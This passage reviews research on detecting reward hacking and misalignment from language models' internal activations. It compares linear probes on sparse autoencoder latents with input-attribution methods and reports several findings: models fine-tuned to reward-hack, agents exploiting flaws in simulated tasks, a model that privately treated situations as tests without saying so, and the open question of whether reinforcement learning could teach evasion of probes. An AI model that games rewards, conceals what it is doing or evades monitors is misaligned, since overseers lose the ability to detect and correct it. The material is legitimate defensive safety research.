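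Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, give accuracy figures for smaller models. They fine-tuned versions of Falcon, Llama and Qwen with 7 to 8 billion weights on different shares of reward-hacking examples. Their monitor applies linear classifiers to sparse autoencoder latents at each token, then averages the results over tokens and layers. They trained it only on models with 0% or 100% hacking examples and tested it on the mixtures as well. The table gives its F1 scores for direct answers, using GPT-4o's judgments as the standard:

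| Share of hacking examples | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The scores are fairly high even at 5%, but the classifiers learned to tell the two fine-tuned models apart, not to tell cheating from honest answers by the same model. They may have learned differences in style between the two training sets. The monitor's average output rose with the share of hacking examples, but this would happen whether it measured cheating or exposure to those examples.

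When the models wrote out their reasoning, the signal was highest near the beginning of the answer for Llama and near the end for Qwen. A monitor tuned to catch cheating early in Llama might therefore catch it late in Qwen. For direct answers, the monitor averages over the complete answer, so the scores in the table are for detection with no lead time.

A probe also has to keep working as its model changes. Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, prepared a monitor on an early checkpoint of a coding model without using any model-written examples of cheating. Reinforcement learning then made cheating more common, and the unchanged monitor detected it in a later checkpoint. Developers could therefore have a monitor ready before the problem grows, but they would still need to specify reward hacking as its target.

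### Why developers build probes instead of attribution monitors

Anthropic says it monitors internal activity because a model's words may reveal less than they used to. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites a similar finding by OpenAI about GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore given more priority to methods that inspect internal activity directly. This explains why developers want more than the chain of thought, but not why they don't usually choose input attribution, which also uses a model's internals.

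The amount of computation required is probably one reason. A model with 7 billion weights performs roughly 14 billion arithmetic operations per token, and a probe on a layer of 4,000 numbers adds about 8,000. A gradient-based attribution score needs a backward pass through the model, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and developers have to choose which output to explain. Goodfire notes that a recent Anthropic investigation covered 481 million transcripts. At that scale, tripling the computation for each transcript would be hard to justify for a first check.

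A probe also gives a single number that a computer can compare with a threshold, whereas a person has to interpret an attribution map. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought.

The most serious difficulty for input attribution is that a misaligned disposition may not depend on any part of the prompt. Suppose a model's tendency to give a criminal answer to a request for quick money is 0.3m + b, where m is 1 if the prompt contains "money" and 0 otherwise, and b is a constant. The original model has b = −5 and the misaligned model has b = 5. With an empty prompt as the baseline, attribution assigns "money" the same score, 0.3, in both models. CoinRun's "move right" policy posed the same problem. A latent such as the toxic persona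 could represent b directly, so a probe could detect the difference.

Companies already use probes to detect misuse by users. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes systems at Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which a probe that needs little compute screens conversations for misuse, such as requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and passes suspicious ones to a language model for closer inspection. These probes are not designed to detect a model with the wrong goal, and the systems don't show whether reinforcement learning could teach a model to misbehave without triggering the probe.

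Probes share some of the weaknesses of attribution monitors. A probe shows that information about cheating is present in the model's internal activity, but not that the model's actions depend on it. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* tested activation scores in agents that could earn reward by exploiting flaws in simulated household and shopping tasks. The agents were especially likely to cheat when the environment offered an obvious opportunity, and the researchers concluded that monitors need information about the situation as well as the internal activity. Monitors would also need both for an agent with a proxy goal.

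### What attribution offers after an alarm

An alarm does not explain why a model misbehaved. Lindsey also describes a growing need for investigations of real incidents, which often depend on what "contextual factors" led to a model's decisions. These factors are in the model's input, so attribution could help to identify them. An agent's transcript may contain hundreds of instructions, files and messages. After a probe flags an action, investigators could use attribution to rank these parts, then delete the top few one at a time and rerun the agent after each deletion. They could, for example, rank the parts with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, which scores passages by weighted attention.

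Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives a small, preliminary example. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions it was asked. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Nothing else in the prompts had changed, so the added sentence caused the drop.

After changing the prompt to show that the suspicious sentence triggered the wrong answers, the researchers used the model's internal features to trace how it did so. Features that detected harm interacted with a refusal feature, which reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93%. The researchers had added the suspicious sentence themselves, so they did not need attribution to find it.

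Investigators who don't know what to look for have newer alternatives. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions helped Anthropic find cases where the model treated a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The training does not explicitly reward accurate explanations, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods, including changing the prompt. Shone and Dunlap's comparison of neurons doesn't need labeled examples either, and it helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. However, the neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers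 trained on labeled examples.

Once developers know which latents cause a problem, they can try to prevent it during training. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) used steering to find a small set of latents that control emergent misalignment, then blocked them while fine-tuning the model on the same narrow task. This reduced misalignment across several subjects, but the paper lists prolonged fine-tuning as a limitation. Like attribution to latents, the method starts with a model that has already misbehaved, so it cannot reveal unknown failures, though it can protect the next model from one that is already known.
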